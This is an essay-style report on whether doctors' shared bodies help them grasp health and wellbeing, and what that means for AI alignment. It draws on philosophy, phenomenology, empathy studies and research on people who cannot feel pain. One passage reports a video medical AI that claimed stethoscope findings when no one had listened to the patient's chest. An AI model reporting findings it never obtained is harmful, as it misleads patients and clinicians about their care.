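# Shared human embodiment in medicine and AI's grasp of human wellbeing

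## Health without a settled definition, and the question about AI

A doctor can treat a patient well without being able to say what health is. A woman of forty, for example, has had cramps and bloating most evenings for a year. Her doctor asks what she eats, suspects milk, and has her give it up for two weeks. The cramps stop. She is lactose intolerant, meaning her gut no longer makes enough of the enzyme that breaks down milk sugar, and he tells her she can probably still eat hard cheese. He might well struggle to define health if she asked him to, but her cramps would still have stopped.

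Philosophers have argued over the definition of health for half a century without settling it, while doctors have gone on treating people. This interests researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act on what people intend or value. They need to build systems that respect human values and wellbeing, which are at least as hard to define as health. One explanation of how doctors manage without a settled definition is that they have the same kind of body as their patients. If that is right, an AI system that has learned mainly from text may lack something that more text will not supply. If doctors instead rely on other things, such as reading, asking questions and watching what happens to patients, not having a body may matter much less.

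### Three definitions of health

The American philosopher Christopher Boorse defines health biologically, as the absence of disease. Disease is the failure of some part of the body to perform its function at a statistically normal level, and a function is whatever an organ or process typically contributes, across the species, to survival and reproduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts of Disease and Health* explains that Boorse draws the line at a certain distance below the average for the relevant group, and concedes that the distance is a matter of convention. In the abstract of *A Second Rebuttal On Health* (2014), on PhilArchive, he calls this a "value-free scientific notion", which a physiologist could in principle apply without asking whether the condition is bad to have.

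The Swedish philosopher Lennart Nordenfelt bases his account of health on the whole person. In *Understanding the Concept of Health*, Nordenfelt (2007) describes his opponents as holding that the concepts of health and disease are value-free in the way that those of atom, metal and rain are. On his own account, a person is healthy to the degree that she can, in ordinary circumstances, reach her vital goals, which are roughly the ones she must reach to be even minimally happy over the long run. Someone with a small, slow-growing tumour might meet this standard for years. In his chapter of *Health, Illness and Disease*, Nordenfelt asks whether health is compatible with disease and remarks that our intuitions vary.

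The World Health Organization's 1948 constitution sets a much higher standard, defining health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being" and not merely the absence of disease. *On concepts of positive health* (Nordenfelt, 2017) takes this definition as the starting point for modern attempts to analyse health as more than the absence of illness. An obvious objection is that few people would count as healthy for long if health required "complete" well-being.

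The three definitions disagree about the woman with the cramps. Most human populations lose the ability to digest milk sugar after weaning, so on Boorse's definition her gut is working normally for an adult and she has no disease. If she is compared only with other Danes, most of whom digest milk all their lives, she does have one. Boorse's critics challenge him on this choice of comparison group, and also on tooth decay, which is very common but plainly a pathology. On Nordenfelt's definition, her health depends on whether the cramps keep her from anything that her basic happiness requires. They probably do not, unless her work involves eating dairy. On the World Health Organization's definition, she is unhealthy every evening that she has cramps.

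Her doctor's advice is the same whichever of them is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Germund Hesslow argued more generally in 1993 that most clinical decisions depend on how to improve the patient's condition and don't require deciding whether that condition is a disease.

Doctors have done serious harm with a loose concept of disease. The nineteenth-century physician Samuel Cartwright diagnosed "drapetomania" in enslaved Americans who tried to escape, and psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental illness until the 1970s. Defenders of a biological definition of disease say it would have excluded both, since neither involves a malfunction. Whether or not they are right, having the same kind of body as the people he diagnosed did not keep Cartwright from making this mistake.

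### Three theories of wellbeing

The World Health Organization defines health in terms of "wellbeing", which is also hard to define. In its general sense, wellbeing is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Philosophers usually sort theories of it into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well in so far as it contains pleasure and lacks pain. The standard objection is that, on this view, someone whose friends secretly despise her loses nothing so long as she never finds out. Desire theorists hold that wellbeing is getting what one wants. They can explain what the deceived person lacks, since she wanted real friends, but their view seems to imply that the next cigarette is good for a smoker who wants it. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. They have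 to explain who decides what belongs on the list and what it implies about a contented hermit. Philosophers in all three camps can agree that the woman is better off without the cramps.

### Health as a model for "human values"

Alignment researchers face a similar problem. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which analyses 94 papers, describes a large technical literature on aligning AI with human values whose writers have seldom examined what those values are. Medicine is an attractive precedent because it has had real successes in practice, even though its aim, health, has no generally accepted definition.

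The comparison between health and wellbeing predates the current debate about AI. In *The Moral Landscape* (2010), the neuroscientist Sam Harris used it to defend a science of morality against readers who thought wellbeing was too vague a basis for one. Physical health, he wrote, "resists precise definition, and yet it is indispensable". Today a person might count as healthy if she has no detectable disease, can exercise, and will probably reach her eighties in decent shape. If medicine can ever prevent ageing, people may regard a five-hundred-year-old who cannot run a marathon as badly disabled. The standard can change greatly without becoming arbitrary, and the difference between a healthy person and a dead one remains clear.

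In *Response to Critics of The Moral Landscape*, Harris (2011) replaced "well-being" with "health" in the objections to his view to show that they would count equally against medicine. He also gave an example of how a loose concept can still guide a decision. A man who asks for a full neurological examination because he can jump only 30 inches is wasting his doctor's time. But if he is a professional basketball player who could jump 40 inches all his adult life, he has lost a quarter of his jumping height and the doctor should worry.

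The philosopher Russell Blackford, whose review Harris was answering, had argued that "well-being" may be shorthand for several deeper values, which reasonable people could weigh differently, so no single answer would bind them all. Harris replied that a basketball orthopaedist and a yoga orthopaedist may also disagree, but only about small departures from a standard of health that plainly excludes smallpox. In *Morality, Health, and Science*, the physicist Sean Carroll accepted the parallel but argued that the argument from health has exactly the same flaw as the argument about morality. Harris's reply seems convincing for extreme cases. It is weaker for the cases between them, which would make up most of the work of an AI system that advises people about jobs, treatments or marriages.

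Writers on alignment compare AI with medicine in more than one way. *Positive Alignment* (2026) argues that AI should help people flourish as well as avoid harming them, just as a doctor should promote health as well as prevent disease. It does not adopt any one philosophical theory of a good life, and treats flourishing as dependent on many interacting elements.

In the LessWrong discussion *Don't use the phrase "human values"*, one participant defends the phrase as a deliberately vague placeholder. He argues that naming a specific target starts an argument about that target, when the hard technical problem is how to point a mind at any target at all. He expects to understand better over time what the phrase refers to. Another participant objects to a broad reading of the phrase, on which it covers whatever human-like minds can want. The fact that such minds can want chocolate cake doesn't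 determine how to weigh cake against avoiding disease, which a decision would require.

A stricter position holds that talk of aligning AI with human values is incoherent without at least a preliminary definition of them. If people have no values in any definite sense, there is nothing for a system to match. This position conflicts with the medical precedent less than it seems to, because a preliminary definition can be rough, and medicine has several rough ones. But medicine doesn't rely on definitions alone. Patients complain when a treatment makes them worse, and bodies often heal when the doctor does very little, whereas nothing comparable steers an AI system back towards good aims. The medical precedent applies to AI only to the extent that AI has a counterpart to whatever makes up for the missing definition in medicine.

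### The proposed difference

Doctors and patients have similar bodies, and this may help make up for the lack of a settled definition of health. A doctor has been hungry, feverish, short of breath and in pain, and can draw on those experiences when a patient describes a symptom, which this report calls bodily empathy. On this view, embodiment, meaning having a living body with needs and sensations, gives the doctor a working sense of health that she never has to put into words. An AI system has no such body, so it would have to get that sense from somewhere else or do without it.

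Doctors also rely on what patients tell them, not just on their own experience of having a body. *Taking embodiment seriously in public policy and practice* (Roberts, 2023) describes how clinics set a pacemaker, the implant that sends electric pulses to a slow heart. Staff speed the patient's heart up and slow it down while asking how she feels, because too fast a setting leaves people agitated and too slow a one leaves them tired. A technician could not find the right setting through sympathy alone. Roberts also stresses how much bodies differ. Much of what is known about heart disease comes from men, so doctors sometimes mistake a woman's heart attack for anxiety. Even a doctor and patient have the same kind of body only to a degree.

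A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text in short pieces, each a word or part of a word, and at every point the model assigns a probability to each piece that might come next. If it gave the piece that actually follows a probability of *p*, it incurs a penalty of −log *p*, which is small when *p* is high and large when *p* is low. An algorithm then shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text. Predicting how a nurse's note continues after "unable to keep fluids down" is easier for a model that has learned something about dehydration, so the training favours learning it. Many recent models also take images, using a component that turns pictures into numbers the model can process alongside words, and developers train them on pictures together with text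 about them. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to build an automatic scorer and adjust the model towards answers that score well. Some developers use another AI system's judgements in place of people's. The model has no body at any stage, but it learns from a vast record left by people who have one.

The problem of grounding is whether such a record can connect the word "nausea" to the feeling of nausea, and not just to other words. Optimists can reply that the structure of the world may lead many different learners to the same concept of wellbeing. Wellbeing would then be what alignment researchers call a natural abstraction.

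### Applying, feeling and aiming

Asking whether an AI system "understands" wellbeing conflates three abilities that can exist separately. The first is applying the concept correctly, which means telling who is doing well or badly and what would help. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that AI systems must share human concepts before anyone can hope to align them with human values. It gives the example of a child who thinks the taller glass holds more liquid because she does not yet have the concept of volume. The adult beside her, looking at the same glasses, knows the amounts are equal. The second ability is acquaintance, which is knowing what an experience is like from having had it. The third is aiming at wellbeing, which means that the system (or the doctor) is actually trying to make a person better off.

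Suppose a language model reads the messages that chemotherapy patients send between treatments, and reliably flags those in danger of dehydration. It also identifies a man who has stopped vomiting but still feels too sick to eat, and a patient who would rather put up with a dreadful week than accept a lower dose. This model applies the concept of nausea well. It also applies the concept of wellbeing well, since it takes into account that the option causing the least nausea is not always the best one for the patient. Yet we have no reason to think it has ever felt sick. We also can't infer its aims from its good judgements, since an insurer could use the same judgements to work out which patients will tolerate a cheaper drug without complaining.

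A woman retching into a basin on the ward knows what nausea is like as well as anyone can. She may still think the man sitting quietly in the next chair feels fine when he is nauseated too, because the drugs that stop vomiting often don't stop nausea. Her knowledge of nausea also doesn't by itself make her want to help him.

Her son wants above all for her to feel better. He has a strong stomach and has hardly ever been sick. He brings her a pot of her favourite stew, and the smell makes her sick again.

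Having a body matters most directly to acquaintance, more or less by definition. Whether it also makes people better at applying the concept, or more inclined to aim at it, is a separate question, and a system that lacks the feeling could do well or badly at either. Even on acquaintance, the contrast with doctors is less sharp than it first appears. Most oncologists have never had chemotherapy, but they have felt nausea from a stomach bug or a rough ferry crossing. The argument from the shared body depends on how close those experiences come to what the patient is going through.

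## What a shared body is said to give the clinician

The fullest argument that doctors understand patients partly through their own bodies comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that describes experience from the point of view of the person having it. Phenomenologists who write about medicine think that bodies play a part in how anyone understands anyone else, and that doctors do their job worse when they forget this. Their claim is broader than the idea that a doctor with migraines will be kinder to other people with migraines.

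### The body one has and the body one is

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, asked what happens when a person touches her left hand with her right. The left hand is an object with a size and a position, like a cup, but it also feels the touch. In German, *Körper* is the body as an object, and *Leib* is the body as its owner lives it. The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty based his account of perception on the lived body. He wrote, "I am in my body, or rather I am my body" (quoted in Grīnfelde, 2023, *Body objectified?*).

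Most of the time people hardly notice the body they are. A woman climbing the stairs thinks about the door at the top without noticing her legs or lungs. When she has pneumonia, she notices every breath, and her chest becomes an object she has to manage. A doctor has to deal with both the body a patient lives in and the body as an object. *Empathy is proprioceptive* (Schmidsberger and Löffler-Stastka, 2018) gives the example of a doctor who shakes a patient's hand and then picks up an instrument to look into his eye. She is dealing with a person during the handshake, but as she looks through the instrument at tiny structures at the back of his eye, the person fades from her attention.

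Carl Edvard Rudebeck, a Swedish general practitioner, applied this to bodily empathy in general practice, where patients present many complaints as sensations before anyone has measured anything. He writes that bodily experience can be directed outwards to the world, inwards to the physical body, or back to the body as oneself. A breathless man might complain that he can't walk the dog, that he feels a tightness under his breastbone, or that he has suddenly become old. All three complaints may have the same cause, but a doctor who hears only the one about tightness has missed much of what is wrong.

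In *Touch and relate*, Råsmark, Richt and Rudebeck (2014) looked for bodily empathy among staff who work with disabled children, interviewing five physiotherapists and three special-education teachers at Swedish centres. The staff said their own bodily experience made them more attentive to the children's. They also described closeness that provoked them, and moments when they felt watched or physically limited. The evidence is thin, since it consists of eight people's accounts of themselves, and nobody checked whether the more body-aware among them understood the children any better. *Touch and relate* also describes a weakness in the idea. Bodily empathy depends on common references, and a therapist's reference is her own body. If she has never had trouble with it, relying on it can make it harder to understand a child who has constant physical difficulties.

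### Fuchs and two rival accounts

The German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs makes a more general claim, that empathy begins as a bodily sensation. Suppose a man and a woman are arguing and he gets angry. His voice rises, his face reddens and he leans forward. She feels an unpleasant tension and an urge to back away, and her shrinking posture affects him in turn. Fuchs calls this bodily resonance, and thinks she perceives his anger through it within a fraction of a second, before she has reasoned about it.

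Two older accounts explain the same understanding without giving the body a special role. In the first, people use a theory of how minds work to infer what others think and feel from their behavior. In the second, people imagine being in someone else's situation, notice how they would react, and attribute that reaction to the other person.

A man sits on the edge of the examination couch with his hands on his knees, speaks three words at a time, and insists that he is fine. The doctor could infer that he is in trouble, because she has learned that people who sit like that are usually struggling to breathe and that frightened patients play down their symptoms. She could also imagine being that short of breath and facing a hospital admission, and attribute the fear she imagines to him. On Fuchs's account, however, her own chest tightens as she watches him, and she senses his distress before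 she infers or imagines anything. Fuchs accepts that people also infer and imagine, mostly when this immediate understanding fails, but he denies that these are the basic form of empathy.

These accounts have different implications for a system without a body. The first is compatible with learning the theory from text. The second requires a mind that would react roughly as the patient does. On Fuchs's account, a system without a body could not have the basic kind of empathy, though it might still reach many of the same conclusions by inference. How much this limit matters depends largely on how much of a doctor's understanding comes from resonance, which philosophers can't determine by describing resonance.

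Schmidsberger and Löffler-Stastka agree with Fuchs about resonance but object to his account of imagination. They argue that a doctor who imagines herself in a patient's place learns only how she herself would feel there. One patient they mention deliberately pushed twelve insulin needles in below his own kneecap, and a doctor who imagines doing that will probably not come close to his state of mind. They recommend that the doctor attend to her bodily response as he tells his story, without asking how it would be for her. This may not solve the problem, because what a doctor feels in her own body when she winces at the needles may be nothing like what he felt.

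They also concede that a psychotherapist who knows a patient's history can come to find his delusions understandable, and that this knowledge changes her bodily response to him. If so, resonance depends partly on what the doctor has read and heard, so it isn't an independent source of information and its contrast with inference is weaker.

### One symptom, four kinds of help

A shared body might help a doctor know what a symptom feels like, predict quickly what will hurt, notice when a measurement leaves out something important, and see that her patient's misfortunes could also happen to her. An argument for one of these benefits does not always support the others, as breathlessness shows.

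Nearly every doctor has been out of breath, but probably from something like running for a train, when she knew the cause and recovered once she stopped. A man with heart failure may wake at three in the morning feeling that he is drowning. Patients describe breathlessness variously as hard work, tightness and a hunger for air, and a sprint gives a fair idea of only some of these sensations. A doctor with asthma also knows the tightness. Medical teachers have tried to broaden students' experience through simulation. Loue (2022), in *Teaching and Practicing Humanism and Empathy through Embodied Engagement*, describes a virtual-reality program in which students try to brush their teeth and sort pills with the simulated tremor of Parkinson's disease. The program had no results yet when she wrote, and she found the evidence for this kind of arts-based training hard to assess because published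 reports gave so little detail.

Having been breathless also helps the doctor predict what will make a breathless patient feel worse. She can tell without looking it up that he will hate lying flat and will struggle for breath to answer long questions. Much of this is also in textbooks, which list breathlessness on lying down as a sign of heart failure. But her own experience doesn't help with some of the distinctions she needs to make. Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* that when breathlessness comes with weight gain and worsens on lying flat, it calls for a different consultation from three days of breathlessness with cough and fever. Having a body helps most with discomforts too minor or too obvious for anyone to have written down, and how many of those are really missing from a vast collection of text is an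 empirical question.

Suppose the clip on a patient's finger, which estimates how much oxygen his blood is carrying, shows a normal reading while he is gasping. A doctor who remembers fighting for air may be slower to tell him that nothing is wrong. But she learns from his complaint and the way he looks that the reading has missed something, and her own body at most makes her readier to believe him. Technicians also depend on the patient's report when they adjust cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve directly, and clinics set pacemakers in much the same way. Roberts also cites the legal scholar Mark Flear's argument that officials were slow to recognise the harm from pelvic mesh and metal hip implants partly because the health system gave little weight to patients' reports of pain. The people who discounted those reports had presumably felt pain themselves, so having had that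 experience did not ensure that they took the patients seriously.

The doctor can suffocate too, and she will also die one day. This shared vulnerability may give her a reason to care about the man on the couch, and give him a reason to trust her. It therefore has more to do with aiming at his wellbeing than with knowing what it is. The philosopher Kreitmair, whose analysis appears in *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, distinguishes expressing empathy from the mutual recognition and responsibility in a clinical relationship. A machine might express empathy without being capable of that recognition and responsibility. But sharing a vulnerability doesn't guarantee concern, because it can also frighten a doctor into keeping her distance, just as fear can keep people from visiting a dying friend.

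### The praecox feeling

If doctors can learn about their patients from resonance, they might also learn from its absence. In 1941 the Dutch psychiatrist H. C. Rümke described a feeling of strangeness he had with patients who had schizophrenia. He named it the praecox feeling, after *dementia praecox*, an older name for the illness, and thought it was "the final and most important" guide to the diagnosis.

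*Close, yet so far away* (Vial, Moskalewicz, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024) explains it as a failure of the usual exchange between two bodies. In an easy conversation, people adjust to each other's gestures and gaze without trying. With some patients this doesn't happen, and the psychiatrist notices within minutes, before reflecting on anything the patient has said. She feels far away from the patient even though they are in the same room, an experience the paper calls "close remoteness".

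Its data come from four surveys of psychiatrists, two in New York, one in Britain and one in Poland, with 629 respondents in all. About 84% said they sometimes had feelings about a patient that strongly suggested schizophrenia. Of these 526 psychiatrists, 335 said they could put the feeling into words and did so. The two dominant kinds of metaphor in their descriptions were an object standing between doctor and patient, and the patient as belonging to another world.

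This is good evidence that the experience is common among psychiatrists, at least among those who answer surveys about it. Only the oldest of the four surveys, from New York in 1989, used a random sample. The surveys don't show that the feeling is reliable. To judge that, researchers would need to know whether two psychiatrists who meet the same patient both have it, and how often it occurs with patients who have schizophrenia and with those who don't. The last figure matters a great deal. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of a clinic's patients had schizophrenia, and that the feeling arose with 80% of them and 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 patients, it would arise with 40 of the 50 who had schizophrenia and 95 of the 950 who didn't. A psychiatrist who diagnosed schizophrenia whenever she had the feeling would be wrong about 70% of the time.

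Studies of the feeling's accuracy began to appear in the last two decades. Vial and colleagues call the recent evidence promising but do not try to settle whether doctors should use the feeling to diagnose. The psychiatrist Josef Parnas grants that it has some value for research on schizophrenia but thinks it obviously cannot be a diagnostic tool. Such studies also have to avoid circular reasoning. If psychiatrists partly rely on the feeling when they diagnose, it will match their diagnoses whether or not those are right. And if background knowledge changes resonance, as Schmidsberger and Löffler-Stastka argue, a referral letter that mentions psychosis might cause the feeling.

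A psychiatrist might also feel out of step with a patient because he comes from another country or is autistic. Vial and colleagues themselves compare the praecox feeling to hearing a foreign language. Even a perfectly accurate praecox feeling would not give her the understanding that a shared body is supposed to provide. Like a rash that appeared on the doctor whenever the patient was ill, it would let her diagnose him without giving her any idea of what his life is like.

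### Objections from medicine itself

Every doctor so far has had a human body, yet phenomenologists are among the most vocal critics of how doctors treat patients. Kay Toombs complains that the physician sees a typical example of a disease while the patient is living through an illness. Havi Carel and Fredrik Svenaeus argue that concentrating on disease hinders communication and leaves patients feeling like objects. The physician and philosopher Drew Leder blames the picture of the body as a machine, and asks, "need the mechanic speak lovingly to a car in the shop?" If sharing a body with the patient produced understanding, one would expect fewer of these problems.

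Grīnfelde's study makes the objection harder to dismiss. She interviewed 14 people in Latvia, aged 24 to 39, about their video consultations. Fuchs's account implies that video should make understanding harder, since the doctor and patient are not in the same room. Grīnfelde concluded that on video patients felt less like objects and saw the doctor more as a human being, and that the doctor had to attend to their story because there was no body to examine. The sample is small and young, and six of the 14 had seen psychotherapists, who don't usually examine patients' bodies anyway. Other researchers, studying online psychotherapy, have been more sceptical about it. Still, the interviews suggest that having the patient's body in the room can distract a doctor from the patient as a person.

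Phenomenologists can reply that the fault lies with medical training, which teaches doctors to ignore what they feel in their own bodies. This is plausible, and it fits Leder's complaint that medicine treats the body as a machine. But it implies that a shared body helps only doctors who attend to it in the right way, so much of the credit for good care belongs to the attention. It also doesn't explain errors that better attention to one's own body might make worse, such as healthy doctors' gloomy guesses about life with a disability.

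Another objection, from the history of medicine, is that people have always had bodies but for most of history knew very little about how they worked. Nobody feels the pancreas release insulin or the kidneys correct the acidity of the blood. Physicians had to dissect corpses to learn how the organs were arranged and run experiments to learn what hormones did. Interoception, the sensing of the body's internal state, covers only a small part of homeostasis, the processes that keep temperature, blood sugar and much else within safe limits. High blood pressure, for example, can damage arteries for years without causing symptoms.

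A build-up of carbon dioxide, for example, makes people desperate for air, but a shortage of oxygen alone often doesn't, so a pilot at high altitude can lose consciousness while feeling cheerful. Sensations can also mislead people about what is good for them. A fever feels like part of the illness, although it can help the body fight an infection. A system that learns physiology from books has no obvious handicap here, since people also had to learn it by studying the body from outside.

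One reply is that dissection and experiment show how the body works but not which of its workings matter. A physiologist can measure how much blood a heart pumps in a minute. That figure became important to medicine because people whose hearts pumped too little complained that they couldn't climb the stairs. If nobody had felt ill, medicine would have had no way to tell a disease from a harmless variation, except perhaps by counting deaths.

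This seems right, but it shows only that someone in the process must have a body that can suffer, which is a weaker conclusion than the phenomenologists want. The patient has such a body, and people (or systems) that have never had the symptom can hear or read the patient's complaints. To show that the doctor's own body matters, the phenomenologists would need cases in which patients' reports were available and a listener without a similar body still made mistakes.

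### Chatbots' replies and doctors' replies

Comparisons of written replies to patients could provide such cases, but most so far have favoured chatbots over health workers. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies in which raters judged the empathy of answers from both. In 13 of the studies, at least one chatbot scored significantly higher than the health workers. The other two concerned dermatology.

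The reviewers pooled data from 13 studies and found a standardised mean difference of 0.87 in favour of the chatbots, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.20. This measure is the gap between the two average scores divided by their spread:

*d* = (average for chatbots − average for humans) / standard deviation

If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen chatbot reply beats a randomly chosen human one with probability Φ(*d*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. For *d* = 0.87 this is 73%, the figure the review reports. The review also describes the gap as roughly two points on a ten-point scale.

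Results varied very widely around the average, from −0.99 for one of the dermatology studies, where the doctors did better, to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints. The review's measure of inconsistency, I², was 97%, so chance explains very little of the variation. Fourteen of the 15 studies measured empathy with unvalidated methods, often a single question. The other, in neurology, used a validated questionnaire and found an advantage of only 0.15 for the chatbot, the smallest of any pooled study that favoured it.

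None of the raters was the patient who had asked the question. They were doctors, nurses, students, members of the public, or patients standing in for the original one. All of them judged text, even in the one study where the patients had heard the replies spoken. Clinicians replied to their own patients, with access to the patients' records, in only two studies, and several studies took their questions from online forums where strangers answer for free. A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), pooled four studies and found a difference of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60). The two reviews share some studies, so the second adds less support than it might seem to.

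Part of the chatbots' advantage probably comes from having time. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, took 65 questions from a medical forum and asked 1,454 people to imagine being the patient and rate one reply each. Chatbot replies averaged 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and doctors' replies 2.60. Trained coders, who didn't know which replies came from chatbots, found more reassurance and more acknowledgement of feelings in the chatbots' replies. The widest gap was in how rushed the replies seemed, with doctors averaging 2.42 and chatbots 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 3. A doctor who answers strangers between other tasks may understand them fully without saying so.

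The experiment also varied who readers believed had written each reply. Any reply scored higher when readers thought a doctor had written it. Chatbot replies that readers took for a doctor's scored highest, at 3.65, and doctors' replies that they took for a chatbot's scored lowest, at 2.33. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* reports the same effect from nine studies of emotional support with 6,282 participants, in which identical AI replies seemed more empathic when people attributed them to humans. Readers apparently want a reply to come from a person, but they are poor at telling from the text whether it does.

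Some recent results are less favorable to chatbots. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study of end-of-life care in an intensive care unit, 30 healthcare professionals rated explanations written by doctors, by an AI system, or by doctors revising the system's drafts. The raters saw no clear difference in empathy between the doctors' explanations and the AI's. An estimated 43% of the doctors' empathy scores and 42% of the AI's were four or higher, compared with 85% for the drafts that doctors had revised.

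Fuchs could fairly object that all this evidence leaves out posture, breathing, tone of voice and everything else that resonance is supposed to work on. Shah and colleagues, most of them at Google, included some of these cues by building an AI system that talks to patients by live video. They compared it with three primary care doctors and two other AI systems in 120 simulated consultations. Ten junior doctors played the patients and gave the scores. Empathy was one of the areas where the primary care doctors outscored the system by the most.

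That result fits the phenomenologists' case, but the trial is weak evidence for it. The actors knew when they were talking to a human doctor, and Ruben and colleagues' experiment suggests that this belief alone would raise the scores. Raters also disagreed a good deal about empathy. When two actors played the same scenario, the agreement between their rankings was 0.44, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 real patients described their symptoms to a chatbot before a clinic visit. They were highly satisfied with the chatbot, but no doctor held the same text conversation for comparison.

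The video system's mistakes are more informative than its empathy scores. While testing one patient's eye movements, it told him to "follow my finger", though it had no finger. It sometimes reported stethoscope findings when nobody had listened to the patient's chest. In both cases it seems to have said what a doctor with hands and ears would say at that point. Yet it also corrected the inhaler technique of an actor with asthma, though like most doctors it has never needed an inhaler. When he showed how he used his, the system noticed that he hadn't shaken it, was holding it too far from his mouth and was breathing in at the wrong moment, and it talked him through doing it properly.

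None of these comparisons isolates the effect of having a body, because doctors and chatbots also differ in how much time they have, how much they write and what they learned from. A cleaner test would compare otherwise similar people, some of whom have never had the sensation in question. Comparing people born unable to feel pain with people who can feel it comes close to this.

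## Judging pain without ever having felt it

A very small number of people are born unable to feel physical pain, a condition called congenital insensitivity to pain. Pain usually begins in nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to heat, pressure or chemicals strong enough to damage the body. In people with the condition, these cells never developed or don't send their signals. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (2006) reported one cause, found in three families from northern Pakistan. Family members who felt no pain had mutations in a gene called SCN9A, which nociceptors need to build a channel that lets sodium in. Without that channel, the cells can't signal damage to the body.

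Children with the condition bite their tongues and fingertips, walk on broken bones and damage their eyes without noticing. Paul, whose story appears in Macmillan's *The Stuff of Superheroes*, remembers breaking his own fingers as a boy because his parents wouldn't give him crisps before dinner. "I have a hard time showing empathy to someone who is in pain," he says. That is his own assessment, and someone can struggle to sympathise with pain while being quite good at recognising it.

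People like Paul are a good test of the argument from the shared body. They have bodies, get hungry and frightened, and have heard about pain all their lives, but they have never felt it. If people recognise pain in others by drawing on their own, Paul should be bad at recognising it, and the kind of mistakes he makes should show how having felt pain helps.

### Twelve patients and three tasks

Nicolas Danziger, a neurologist at a pain clinic in Paris, found 12 such patients and compared them with a large group who felt pain normally. According to the blogger Neurocritic (2006), in *Misery and Empathy*, the researchers checked the patients' condition by pricking, pinching and pressing their limbs and faces and applying heat at 50°C and cold at 0°C. None of the patients flinched, grimaced or reported discomfort. The patients then judged other people's pain in three ways, and Danziger, Prkachin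 and Willer (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, found a clear deficit in only one of the three.

On a questionnaire, patients rated how much various events would hurt someone else, from a mosquito bite to having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. Their ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, did not differ from the control group's. This is probably the easiest task to do from hearsay, since people who have never felt a dentist's drill have still heard how much it hurts.

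The patients also watched people's faces and judged whether those people were in pain, and again they did about as well as the controls. Someone who has never felt pain can still see a wince, and growing up among people who do feel pain gives them many chances to learn what it means.

The patients who had never felt pain were worse at judging it when they watched accidents. The researchers took clips from a website of amateur videos, including a skateboarder landing on his back, a woman falling forward on a treadmill and a gymnast dropping from the horizontal bar. The clips didn't show the injured person's face or include any sounds of pain. The patients rated these injuries as less painful than the controls did, found them less upsetting, and disagreed with one another more.

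Danziger and his colleagues suggest that people who feel pain normally judge such clips by their own past injuries, and that the patients have no comparable experience to use. But the patients have had falls too, probably more than most people, and got up feeling fine. They may instead have learned the wrong lesson about falls from that experience.

The disagreement among the patients was related to their emotional empathy. Everyone filled in a questionnaire about how readily they pick up the feelings of others, and the patients with higher scores saw much more pain in both the faces and the accidents. The controls showed no such relation. A general habit of giving high numbers can't easily explain this, because controls with that habit should have shown the same relation. A likelier explanation is that people who can feel pain don't need to be especially sympathetic to know that a treadmill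 accident hurts, whereas a patient who has never felt pain only finds out by taking an interest in people who have. If so, concern for others makes up for some of the missing experience and helps these patients apply the concept of pain.

Twelve patients is a lot for such a rare condition, but too few to reliably detect a moderate difference. Suppose the patients' true average on the questionnaire about events was half a standard deviation below everyone else's. The average of 12 people is uncertain by about 1/√12, or 0.29, standard deviations, so even with an unlimited number of controls, a conventional test would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The patients may therefore well have been slightly worse at the tasks on which they seemed normal. The link with empathy is uncertain for the same reason. If the correlation in a group of 12 is 0.7, for example, the true value could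 plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 0.9. The deficit on the accident clips was large enough to show up despite the small sample.

Hedrih (2025), in *People with psychopathic traits feel less pain*, reports that in a Dutch experiment, people who were less sensitive to electric shocks tended to underestimate other people's pain. Everyone in the experiment could feel pain, so this might be a milder version of what Danziger found. But people with more psychopathic traits were also less sensitive to the shocks, and they may underestimate others' pain because they don't care about it.

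People who do feel pain have the opposite difficulty with someone like Paul. *Perspective matters* describes an experiment in which 36 healthy young adults considered painful events happening to people who could feel pain and to people who, for medical reasons, could not. The participants reported less empathy for those who could not, whether or not they had been through the event themselves. This is reasonable as far as pain is concerned, because the person feels none. But a broken ankle is still bad for a man who can't feel it, and it may be worse for him than for others because he will keep walking on it. An observer who considered only how much the ankle would hurt her would misjudge how he was doing.

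### What the brain scans rule out

One popular explanation of empathy for pain is mirror matching. According to this theory, when a man sees a stranger shut her hand in a car door, his brain activates some of the same circuits that would be active if the hand were his own, and this is how he knows that it hurts. The evidence came mostly from brain scans, which showed that two regions, the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex, become more active both when people are hurt and when they see someone else hurt. If mirror matching explains this activity, there should be much less of it in people who have never felt pain.

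In 2009 Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron tested this by scanning 13 patients and 13 controls as they looked at injured body parts and at faces in pain. Jarrett (2009) reports in *The empathic powers of those who can't feel pain* that both regions became active in patients and controls alike. Danziger says in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can't feel mine* that his team had expected "a huge difference between the two groups".

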